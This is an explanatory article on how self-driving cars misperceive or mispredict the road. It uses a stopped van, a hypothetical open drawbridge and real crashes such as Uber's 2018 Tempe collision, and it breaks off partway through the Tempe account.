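# When a self-driving car is wrong about the road: perception failures, prediction failures and the open drawbridge

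## How a driving system forms its picture of the road

The software that steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car works from an internal picture of the road, which engineers call a world model. It rebuilds this picture from sensor data many times a second. The picture includes where the lanes run, what stands or moves on them, and how fast. Crashes can happen when the picture is wrong, or when it is right but the system wrongly predicts what comes next.

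The best-known systems in the United States are Waymo's and Tesla's. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that have driven more than 200 million miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla sells private cars with a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives while the owner watches the road. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions and purchases. Tesla also runs a smaller taxi service, Robotaxi, in some cities with nobody at the wheel.

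### From sensor to brake

The classic design splits the work into stages. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), a paper on self-driving software, frames them as three questions: what is around the car (perception), what is likely to happen next (prediction), and what the car should do (planning). In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h, and a white delivery van is stopped in its lane sixty metres ahead with its hazard lights flashing.

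A camera records colour and brightness, so it picks up a white rectangle and a blinking amber light. It is the only usual sensor that can read a sign or tell red from green. It does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it from size, perspective and changes between images.

Lidar measures distance directly by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. A pulse that hits the van comes back after about 400 nanoseconds, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light is sixty metres. Thousands of pulses trace the shape of the van's rear doors. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but less finely. The frequency of its echo also shifts with the speed of whatever reflected it. Here the echo shows the gap closing at 50 km/h, which is the car's own speed, so the van is standing still. Radar also works through rain, fog and dust that blind a camera, which is one of the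 reasons Waymo gives for carrying all three sensors. All three detect objects better than they detect missing ground. A hole or an open bridge span, called a "negative obstacle", may show up only as echoes that never return.

The perception software combines the sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and speed. A stopped van might be listed as "van, sixty metres, own lane, 0 km/h". Some systems also report free space, the area that the sensor readings show to be drivable and empty. Detecting no object in an area is weaker evidence that it is empty, because the sensors may not have been able to see it.

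The software also works out where the car is. Satellite positioning can be several metres off, enough to place the car in the wrong lane, so many systems match the kerbs, poles and building fronts they detect to a stored map. The map then supplies lane edges, stop lines and speed limits. A system's map prior is what it expects of a place, based on a stored map or past drives, before any sensor data arrive.

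The prediction stage uses the objects and lanes to output a set of possible futures, usually several seconds long, with a probability for each. For example, it might give a stopped van a 95% chance of staying put and a 5% chance of pulling out.

The planner then compares paths. In the textbook version, it calculates each path's expected cost by multiplying the path's cost in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adding the results. Suppose passing the van at full speed has a cost of 0 if the van stays and 100 if it pulls out, while slowing down and swinging wide has a cost of 2 either way. With a 5% chance that the van pulls out, passing at full speed has an expected cost of 5, so the planner selects the slower, wider path. It sends this path to a controller as a trajectory, which is a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, and the controller converts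 it into a steering angle and brake pressure.

At 50 km/h, the system has less time for all this than one might expect from a distance of sixty metres. Braking at a firm 4 metres per second squared takes about 24 metres, and half a second of delay adds another 7. If an error hides the van for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres in that time, leaving 32 metres for a stop that needs 31.

### Telling the failures apart

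A perception failure is an error about the present. For example, the software mistakes a van for background clutter, places it in the wrong lane, or misjudges its speed. A speed error does its harm a few seconds later, but it is still a perception failure because it concerns how fast the van is moving now.

In a prediction failure, the system perceives the present correctly but is wrong about what will happen next. It gets the van's position and speed right, but puts the chance of the van pulling out at one in a hundred, although the van's indicator is on and its front wheels have turned. That estimate lowers the expected penalty for passing at speed from 5 to 1, below the 2 for slowing down, so a planner that is working correctly picks the dangerous path.

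The remaining failures are planning failures, where the system perceived the road and predicted what would happen correctly but still acted badly. It detected the van and correctly predicted that it would stay where it was, but braked too late or passed within inches of it.

The test is to ask about these in order. Was the picture of the present wrong? If it was right, was the expected future wrong? If both were right, was the action wrong? The order matters because errors travel down the chain. A car that missed the van also made no forecast for it and had no reason to steer around it, and someone who scored that as three separate failures would send engineers to fix two stages that had done their jobs. (A brake that fails to deliver the pressure the controller ordered is a mechanical fault, and outside the scheme.)

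The second question is harder to answer. An event forecast at 5% should happen one time in twenty, so its happening doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was bad. To call something a prediction failure, an investigator has to show that the system gave too low a probability to what happened, given what its sensors could detect. That requires a log of the software's forecasts and preferably many similar scenes, because a single crash often isn't enough evidence.

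### Where the stages run together

Real systems are messier than the chain. Perception itself leans on expectation, and has to. If a bus passes between the car and the van, the van vanishes from the sensors for a moment, and a system that believed only the latest frame would delete it. So trackers carry objects forward. A common method, the Kalman filter, starts from where the object ought to be and moves part of the way towards the new measurement:

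new estimate = expected position + K × (measured position − expected position)

K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the filter gives the sensor reading. If the tracker predicts that the van is at 40 metres, lidar measures 36 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 39. This smooths out noise, but a system that gives too much weight to its predictions will be slow to accept a correct reading, and many trackers discard readings that fall too far from the predicted position. Something similar happened in San Francisco in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the robotaxi's software had worked out the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct lidar data.

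A map prior can mislead in the same way, when the map has an open lane where the road now has a trench.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of safety-critical systems, argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that perception should make more use of expectations. They write that conventional perception works backwards from effects (images) to causes (objects), which is inherently error-prone, and that it ranks fleeting sensor data above everything the world model has accumulated. They would have the system use its world model to predict what the sensors should register next, and treat the mismatch as a running measure of how good the model is. The Cruise case fits this view even though the software had an expectation, because it discarded the reading that contradicted it.

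Failures are best sorted by what the error was about, regardless of which piece of code produced it. An error about the current position of the back of a bus is a perception failure, even if it came from a forecast made half a second earlier.

The way companies now build the software causes a second kind of blurring. In an older modular system, separate programs handle each stage and pass on a fixed set of facts, which makes faults easy to trace but loses information. If the system passes on only a vehicle's type, position and speed, the prediction stage never receives the fact that the van's front wheels are turned. In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, calls such hand-overs "leaky abstractions" and gives the example of chickens at the roadside. Judging whether they mean to cross can depend on small leg movements,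 and engineers don't want to write a separate detector for those. An end-to-end network avoids the problem by mapping sensor data to a path or steering commands through intermediate numbers whose meaning is set during training.

"End-to-end" can refer to how a system is trained or to its being a single undivided network, though. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that the term describes a way of training. When the final driving decision is bad, training sends a correction back through the whole network, including the part that reads the sensors. Developers can train a system with separate parts this way, as well as one undivided network. The answers to the three questions depend on whether the system produces anything readable between the sensor data and the final decision.

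### Waymo's design and Tesla's

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components that the company trains together. The first, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects, their meaning, and "embeddings", which are lists of numbers that carry details engineers haven't named. The second is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It processes camera images to identify unusual situations. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The encoder alone would classify the lane as drivable, but the language model can add a reason to turn around. Waymo concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial judgement, so it pairs the language model with the faster encoder.

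Both feed the third component, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by Waymo's head of machine-learning platforms (Tsui, 2026), lists driving actions and predictions about other road users side by side as outputs of this decoder. So an engineer at Waymo can check the list of objects and answer the first question of the test fairly directly. The second question is harder to answer, because the forecast that the decoder outputs alongside the trajectory may not be the one that shaped it.

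The stored map is one more input, in Waymo's account, something like a memory that helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The hardware is plentiful. The newest Waymo taxi, the Ojai, carries 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*. (Confusingly, Waymo (2026) uses the name "Waymo World Model" for something else, a scenario generator that invents realistic scenes for testing and has no part in the car's picture of the road.)

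Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This layer guards well against planning failures, but its value against perception failures is less clear. If the system has missed a van, the layer may not block a path through it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard that tests actions against the system's world model depends on that model being right, and Waymo lists signals for the layer's checks among the World Decoder's outputs.

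Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Its cars have eight cameras. They have no lidar or radar, according to *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Asterisk's comparison of the two companies' taxis. In June 2026, Elluswamy described one large network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation, audio and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In his example, seven cameras and thirty seconds of history produce roughly two billion units of input for two units of output. He warned that with so much input, a network can pick the wrong cause and learn to brake for waving branches.

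The current version, FSD v15, began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) describes its core as a vision encoder that feeds a model of about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which outputs the driving actions. Elluswamy said that the network also produces vehicle detections, traffic lights, road boundaries and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and that engineers use these to trace a bad action to whatever the network failed to understand. In his February talk, he added that Tesla can attach some of these outputs in training and detach them when the car drives. The outputs are useful evidence but not conclusive. If the reconstruction contains the van, the information was somewhere in the network, but the steering command may not have used it.

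The car's screen gives the driver less information than it used to. Older versions of FSD drew the vehicles and lanes they had detected, while version 15 shows Reality View, a generated video of the surroundings. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this view, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Teslarati instead describes a separate model of about 1 billion parameters that shares only the vision encoder with the driving model. If Teslarati is right, a van on the screen shows that the encoder registered a van, but it shows little about what the driving model did next.

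Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says an undivided network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale", partly because nobody can test its parts separately. Tesla's Elluswamy grants that modules are easier to debug but thinks they limit performance too much. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate the gap. That seems right based on the published descriptions, since both companies train on the final driving decision and keep some readable outputs. However, Waymo builds these outputs into the system that drives the car, while Tesla uses them largely for debugging. This difference could substantially affect how much anyone can establish after a crash.

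### Who has to catch the error

The standard scale for how much of the driving a system does comes from the engineering association SAE International and runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
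| 3 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | System | A person in the car, on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a person could | System | System |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, times of day and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. A robotaxi's domain might be one city, in any weather except snow. Fallback is the response when a system cannot continue as planned, because a part has failed or the car is about to leave its domain. Its aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as standing on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. At Level 3, the person in the car is the first to be responsible for the fallback. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation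 Systems* (2021), if that person does not respond, the car can resort to something cruder, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not their skill. In SAE International's own example, a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. By the same logic, a Level 2 system that drives very well is still Level 2. The same software can also be used in different roles. Elluswamy said on Tesla's latest earnings call that customers would get the same software as the Robotaxis with v15, as techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports. In a customer's car it is driver assistance, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* makes the owner responsible for speed and control at all times. Tesla runs Robotaxis unsupervised in Austin, Dallas, Houston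 and three Florida cities. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, makes the same distinction, classing Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving.

The level of automation determines who is supposed to notice the stopped van. At Level 2, the driver must notice that the car is not slowing and brake, probably without a warning, because the software can't warn about a van it hasn't detected. At Level 3, the lack of warning is worse because the person in the car is waiting for a request to take over. At Level 4, the system is solely responsible, and something has to trigger its fallback. A hardware fault usually will. Elluswamy described two computers in every Tesla, each with a copy of the neural networks, so that one can take over if the other fails. But two copies of a network that receive the same images will tend to miss the same van, and the car will continue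 at 50 km/h because no fault has been detected.

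## The open drawbridge as a test case

An open drawbridge is a harder test than the stopped van because the danger is missing road, and there may be no object in the car's path for the perception software to detect. A system that treats the road as clear whenever it detects no object will keep driving.

The open drawbridge is a hypothetical case. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a self-driving car driving off one. That is only weak evidence that the cars handle open drawbridges well, because the number they have encountered is not public.

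Self-driving cars do operate in places with drawbridges. El Español's *Waymo abre su servicio a todos los usuarios de Miami* (2026) lists drawbridges among the local difficulties for Waymo's taxis, along with flooded streets and tropical storms. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride*, the April announcement that the Miami service was open to everyone, mentions downpours but not bridges. The Netherlands has many movable bridges, and nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD (Supervised) had covered about 24 million kilometres there by mid-2026 "without any relevant incidents", according to *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. RDW gives no figures for bridges, however, and each of those cars had a driver who could brake.

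The closest real event happened in Chongqing, China, in August 2025, when a driverless taxi run by the Chinese technology company Baidu fell into a construction pit three metres deep. Its passenger was unhurt. Witnesses said workers had fenced off the pit with barricades and warning signs, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. It was unclear whether the car had struck the barrier, so nobody outside Baidu can say whether the software missed the barricade, the pit or both.

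### What the car's sensors meet

Drawbridges open in three main ways, and they look quite different from the driver's seat.

A bascule bridge has one or two leaves that tilt upwards on hinges. If the hinge is on the car's side, a fully raised leaf looks like a wall, and any of the car's sensors should detect it. The system would brake even if it did not recognise the obstacle as a bridge. The danger is harder to detect in the first seconds of the lift. When a leaf 25 metres long has tilted by 5°, its tip is about 2 metres up, so it looks much like the hump of an ordinary bridge and hides the gap beyond it. If the hinge is on the far side, the near end of the leaf lifts away from the road, and the car faces the gap first, with the underside of the leaf behind it.

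On a vertical lift bridge, the whole span rises level between two towers, leaving a gap in the road and a large structure overhead. Cars pass under footbridges and sign gantries every day, so driving software has to learn to ignore things well above the road, and it could ignore a raised span too.

A swing bridge opens by turning on a pivot until it lies along the channel. The gap starts at perhaps a metre on one side of the road and grows to the length of the span. Nothing blocks the car's path. Ahead there is only water, and the road continues on the other bank.

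### The warnings, and the distance needed to stop

A car normally passes several warnings before it reaches an open drawbridge. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US national rulebook for signs and signals, sets them out. Caltrans' *Traffic Control for Movable Bridges* (2026) is California's version of the relevant chapter. It adapts the 2023 federal text, which the Federal Highway Administration has since replaced with a revised edition (FHWA, 2026).

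Drivers approaching a drawbridge first see an advance sign reading DRAW BRIDGE, except on city streets where it would be impractical. Florida requires the sign, and its transport department, FDOT, adds a flashing beacon where drivers would have a continuous view of a signal for less than about ten seconds.

Next, each approach has at least two traffic lights and a stop line. Some bridges have ordinary three-colour signals, which normally show green between openings. Others have two red lights, one above the other, which flash alternately when traffic must stop and are otherwise dark. The difference matters to software because a green light is evidence that the deck is in place, while a dark signal could mean either that the deck is in place or that the power has failed.

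The warning gate, a striped arm with flashing red lamps, is up to 50 feet (15 metres) beyond the lights. Its top edge is about 1.2 metres above the road when it is down. The rules call for lightweight construction, so it would not stop a car. Some bridges also have a resistance gate, a physical barrier closer to the water. The bridge tender works the lights, gates and span through interlocked controls, which should keep the span still until the road is closed.

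The last warning is the other traffic. Cars queue behind the stop line, so a car that arrives late reaches the queue before the gate.

Not every drawbridge has both lights and gates. On roads with fewer than 400 vehicles a day, engineers may replace both with other measures they consider appropriate. In towns, they may use lights alone where side streets would make gates ineffective.

How much these warnings help depends on where the car is when it responds. A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

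stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with half a second of delay and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while braking, 43 metres in all.

Where there is no resistance gate, the rules require the warning gate to be at least 100 feet (about 30 metres) from the span. With the gate at that minimum, the lights are at most 46 metres from the edge. A car that first responds as it passes the lights therefore stops with about 2 metres to spare. If it responds only on reaching the gate, it has about 20 metres left for braking and goes over the edge at 45 km/h. On a slower street, at 50 km/h, the whole stop takes 23 metres, so the car would stop in time even if it responded only at the gate.

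Under the rules for fast highways, the resistance gate should preferably be at least 15 metres from the opening, with the warning gate another 30 metres back. That leaves a car just enough room to stop if it reacts only on reaching the warning gate. Bascule and lift bridges are an exception because the resistance gate is often part of the bridge.

These figures assume a dry road. FDOT calls for "slippery when wet" signs ahead of steel-deck bridges. If the tyres provide only half as much braking in the wet, the car needs 77 metres to stop.

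### How small a gap looks

Suppose the car has missed every warning and has to detect the gap itself. It needs to do so at 43 metres or more.

A sensor at height h above a flat road sees a point R metres ahead at an angle of about h/R radians below the horizontal. If a gap of width w begins at that point, its far edge is at distance R + w, and the angle there is h/(R + w). The gap fills the difference between the two angles:

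angle = h/R − h/(R + w) = hw / (R(R + w))

A lidar on the roof of a taxi is about 2 metres above the road. From 43 metres away, a 1-metre gap in the road fills 0.06° of its view and a 50-metre gap fills 1.4°.

A lidar scans the scene in lines. Their spacing varies by model, but 0.2° is a reasonable round figure for a good automotive unit. At that spacing, about seven lines would fall within the 50-metre gap, while the 1-metre gap would fall between two lines roughly 70% of the time. The smaller gap wouldn't span 0.2° until the car was 23 metres away, about half the distance needed to stop.

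Missing ground is much harder to detect than an object of the same size. From 43 metres away, a box one metre high spans a vertical angle of 1.3°, 22 times that of a gap one metre wide, because the sensor sees the gap almost edge-on. Doubling the distance halves the apparent height of the box but cuts that of a narrow gap to about a quarter.

Cameras resolve finer detail than lidar. One with 3,840 pixels across a 120° view has about 0.03° per pixel. A camera behind the windscreen sits lower than a roof lidar, at perhaps 1.4 metres, so every gap looks 30% smaller, and the 1-metre gap is one or two pixels high. The 50-metre gap is about 30 pixels high, which is plenty, but recognising what those pixels show is difficult. At night the gap is a dark band between two stretches of dark road, and software can mistake water for road even by day.

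The warning gate is easier to detect with a camera than with lidar. If the arm is 10 centimetres thick vertically, it spans only 0.13° at 43 metres, so a lidar with lines 0.2° apart could miss it on a given scan. The stripes and flashing lamps that make the gate visible to drivers also make it easier to detect with a camera.

### Why a missing echo proves little

The software can't treat every missing lidar echo as a hole, because echoes often go missing over intact road too and the car would keep braking needlessly. At 43 metres, the beam from a roof lidar meets the road at less than 3°, so most of the light reflects forwards, away from the sensor. A wet surface acts like a mirror and sends even more of the light forwards. Fresh black asphalt absorbs much of the light, and so can fog or dirt on the sensor's window.

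The opposite policy, ignoring missing echoes, makes an open bridge dangerous. Software that fills in the missing data from the road on either side will infer a continuous surface across the gap.

In some cases, the lidar can get stronger evidence of a gap than missing echoes. A beam that just clears the near edge keeps descending at the same shallow slope and drops a further hw/R metres by the far side. For the 50-metre gap, that is 2.3 metres. Most drawbridges stand higher above the water than that, so the beam reaches the far side before it reaches the water. If the far bank has a solid face, the beams hit it just below road level and return from 93 metres away. The lidar would then show road up to 43 metres, and the next several lines, which should have landed at 50, 60 and 70 metres, would all come back from 93. A jump like that is strong evidence of a hole. However, if the far end of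 the span rests on a slender pier, many beams will pass it and glance off the water, again leaving the lidar with only missing echoes.

A system that reports free space is better suited to this case, because the gap stays unconfirmed whether the echoes are missing or come from the wrong distance. The planner can then slow down for unconfirmed road without a specific rule for drawbridges. However, the car will also slow down for patches of wet asphalt.

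### Four routes to the edge

Several quite different errors could put a car in the water, and an investigator would have to separate them.

The most obvious failure is a perception failure in which the gate arm is down and the lights are flashing, but the software doesn't detect them or classifies them as background. Something similar has happened at a railroad crossing. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* (2026) reports that a Tesla using FSD drove through lowered barriers in California at 23 mph.

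A car can also detect a barrier and drive through it anyway. In August 2026, a passenger's video showed a Tesla Robotaxi in Austin, with nobody in the driver's seat, turning towards a kerb extension closed off by flexible plastic posts. The car stopped, crept forward, paused and then pushed through the posts, according to Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*. The stop suggests that the network had registered something. If it misidentified the posts as harmless clutter, perception still failed. If it correctly identified a closed area and the car went ahead, the failure was in planning. The video alone doesn't show which failure occurred. A drawbridge's warning arm is another light barrier that a car could push through, with far worse consequences.

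The stored map could also cause a perception failure, even if the sensors work correctly. Suppose the lidar detects the jump from 43 to 93 metres, but the map contains an unbroken road at that spot and the software discards the readings as noise. Cruise's robotaxi did much the same when its software rejected correct lidar data about the rear of the bus. This error is especially easy to make at a drawbridge because the map is right almost every time a car arrives, so a system that learns from past drives would tend to rely on it.

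The software can also mistake vehicles queuing at the bridge for parked ones. The car then pulls out to pass them, as it would pass a delivery van, and meets no oncoming traffic because the bridge is open.

Mistaking a queue for parked cars is a perception failure, because the software is wrong about what the vehicles are doing now. Its forecast is correct, since parked and queueing cars will both stay where they are for the next few seconds. If the software had correctly identified a queue at a red light and overtaken it anyway, that would be a planning failure. The layout of the gates could make the mistake more dangerous. Under the Caltrans rules, where a bridge has resistance gates, the warning gates need only cover the approach lanes. A car in the oncoming lane could then go round the arm without touching it, leaving only the resistance gate to stop it. On an undivided road without resistance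 gates, the warning gates should cover the full width.

The fourth route is the only one that starts with a prediction failure. The deck is down and the car perceives the road correctly, but when the signal turns yellow, the system underestimates the probability that the bridge will open while the car is still on it. This error alone is unlikely to end in a fall. At 20 metres per second, a car covers the last 46 metres of the approach and a 50-metre span in about five seconds, and the interlock should keep the deck still until the gates are down. The error becomes dangerous if the car stops on the span, perhaps because traffic has backed up on the far side or a fault has triggered its fallback. Stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is a reasonable last resort on most roads, but on a drawbridge the car's safety would depend on the bridge tender noticing it.

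To prove that fourth failure, investigators would need the system's forecast from the moment the light changed. For the other three, they would look for the gate, the gap or the queue in the system's record of what it perceived at the time, which is simpler, provided the system keeps such a record.

### When it pays to brake

Software can rarely determine any of this with certainty, so the planner has to act on probabilities. Suppose a bridge is open for a total of 15 minutes a day. A car that arrives at a random time has about a 1% chance of finding it open, or odds of 1 to 99. This is the prior, the probability before the car's sensors detect anything about the bridge.

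Now the lidar reports a band of missing echoes where the deck should be. Suppose this reading is 20 times as likely when the bridge is open as when it is down. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by 20:

1/99 × 20 = 20/99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%

The bridge is still probably down. If the perception stage passed only its most likely interpretation to the planner, it would report a normal road and omit the 17% chance that the bridge is up.

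A 17% chance that the bridge is open is enough reason to brake, because falling off is so much worse than stopping. Suppose it is 10,000 times as bad. Then the expected harm of driving on is 0.17 × 10,000, or about 1,700 times the harm of stopping. Under this assumption, the car should brake whenever the probability of an open bridge is above 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%.

The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary, and a needless stop can be dangerous or disruptive. On a fast road, the car behind may run into the one that braked. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* (2025), a Waymo taxi stalled for 45 minutes in December 2025 at a tiny bridge in Venice, California, while a boat parade passed underneath, and one resident complained that it had cut off the whole neighbourhood. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact ratio. Even if a fall were only 100 times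 as bad as a stop, the break-even point would be 1%, far below 17%.

With the original ratio, the prior probability of 1% that the bridge is open is already a hundred times the break-even point of 0.01%. So by this calculation the car should stop at every drawbridge, even with no sign of trouble, until it has evidence that the deck is in place. That evidence has to favour a closed bridge by about 100 to 1 to bring the probability down to the break-even point.

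This much evidence is easy to get on an ordinary day. A green signal, a raised gate and a stream of oncoming cars would together probably be more than enough. Failing to detect a red light would not be enough if the software often misses red lights. The odds from the clues can also be multiplied only if the clues are independent. If a low sun has dazzled the only camera covering the signal, the gate and the oncoming lane, all three clues may be wrong together.

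The same arithmetic shows how a map prior can outweigh good sensor evidence. Suppose engineers or the training data have set the system's prior probability that any mapped road is missing at one in a million. The same lidar evidence, at 20 to 1, raises that probability to 0.002%. This is below the break-even point, so a planner working as designed drives on. Marking the bridge as movable on the map and giving it its own prior would fix this.

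Probabilities this small are hard to check. Testers would need about 30,000 correct judgements in a row that a bridge is down to show, with 95% confidence, that the system is wrong less than once in 10,000 such judgements. Simulation can produce that many, but only for the kinds of open bridge that somebody thought to simulate.

Real planners also have more than two options, and the best one is often to slow down early, which adds a few seconds to the trip. At 10 metres per second, the same car can stop in 13 metres, so it can wait until it is that close before deciding whether to stop. At 13 metres, a 1-metre gap fills 0.6° of the lidar's view, ten times as much as at 43 metres, which gives the car better evidence for the decision.

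### A human driver at a missing bridge

Human drivers also drive off missing bridges. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home through an unfamiliar neighbourhood in Hickory, North Carolina. His truck went off the end of a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier and fell about 20 feet (6 metres) into a creek, where he drowned. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across the bridge (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*).

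The lawsuit contains emails from another Hickory resident, who had used the app in September 2020 to report that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November, Google confirmed that it was reviewing her suggestion, and the family says it did nothing more. A Google spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company was reviewing the lawsuit, according to a later version of Schoenbaum's report. The local station WCNC described screenshots in which MapQuest showed a break at the bridge and Google's app did not.

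In self-driving terms, this looks like a perception failure caused in part by a bad map prior. Paxson presumably assumed the road was continuous, and the directions on his phone would have supported that. He probably saw little to correct the assumption, since his family says the night was dark and rainy (Straight Arrow News, *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*). The family alleges that the directions contributed to his death, but it is impossible to know what he would have done without them.

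The bridge also had none of the warnings that drivers get at a drawbridge. State troopers found no barriers or signs on the approach. Neither the town nor the state maintained the bridge, and the developer's company had dissolved, which may be why nobody had closed off the road. With no light, gate or queue to alert him, Paxson had to see the gap itself, in the dark, from far enough away to stop.

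A corrected map might well have prevented this death, because the bridge had been missing for nine years. A drawbridge is open for minutes at a time, so the car has to check on each approach whether the road is there, even if the map records that the span moves and perhaps when it is scheduled to open.

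## Three crashes in which the other road user was detected but mispredicted

Self-driving cars have crashed even when their sensors detected the other road user, because the software mispredicted where it would go. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a bus in San Francisco, and that December two Waymo taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart. These crashes differ from the case of an open drawbridge, where a car's sensors may have nothing to detect.

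The evidence is much better for Tempe than for the other two crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained Uber's logs and published what the software had detected and predicted at each moment. For San Francisco and Phoenix, the main sources are the companies' own recall filings and blog posts, which include no such log.

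### Tempe, March 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, a dry, street-lit road, at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator at the wheel. Uber had equipped it with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and experimental driving software. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the SUV hit her, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian.

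Uber's software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class largely determined the object's goal, meaning where the software assumed it was heading. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. To forecast a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had detected it.

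Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using that history and handled the object as if it had just appeared. Calculating speed from positions takes at least two of them, so without the earlier ones the software couldn't work out that the woman was walking. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the car, and she was moving across its path.

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from Uber's data:

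| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
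| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

When the software kept the same classification for her long enough to build up some tracking history, it forecast that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. When the classification changed, it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, it never forecast that she would cross in front of the car.

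The discarded positions would have been enough to forecast this. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the central kerb, halfway across two turning lanes. After another 1.7 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, so she had walked roughly 3 more metres. At that pace, she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in 2.3 seconds and step into the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived. The log shows her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. A straight line through the two positions would therefore have predicted the conflict almost four seconds ahead, without any information about what she was.

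Even if Uber's software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted her path. It didn't assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Uber could have foreseen this gap, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told the NTSB that they encountered people crossing mid-block, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same.

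### The brakes and the operator

At 1.5 seconds, with the woman partly in its lane and apparently stationary, the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have been sensible for a stationary object sticking out from the left, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan took the car towards the space she was about to enter. By 1.2 seconds, the software had placed her fully in the car's path and could no longer steer around her.

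The car still didn't brake, because Uber's software suppressed braking for the first second of an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate called "jerk"). The operator could take over during that one-second delay, but the software gave no alert. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

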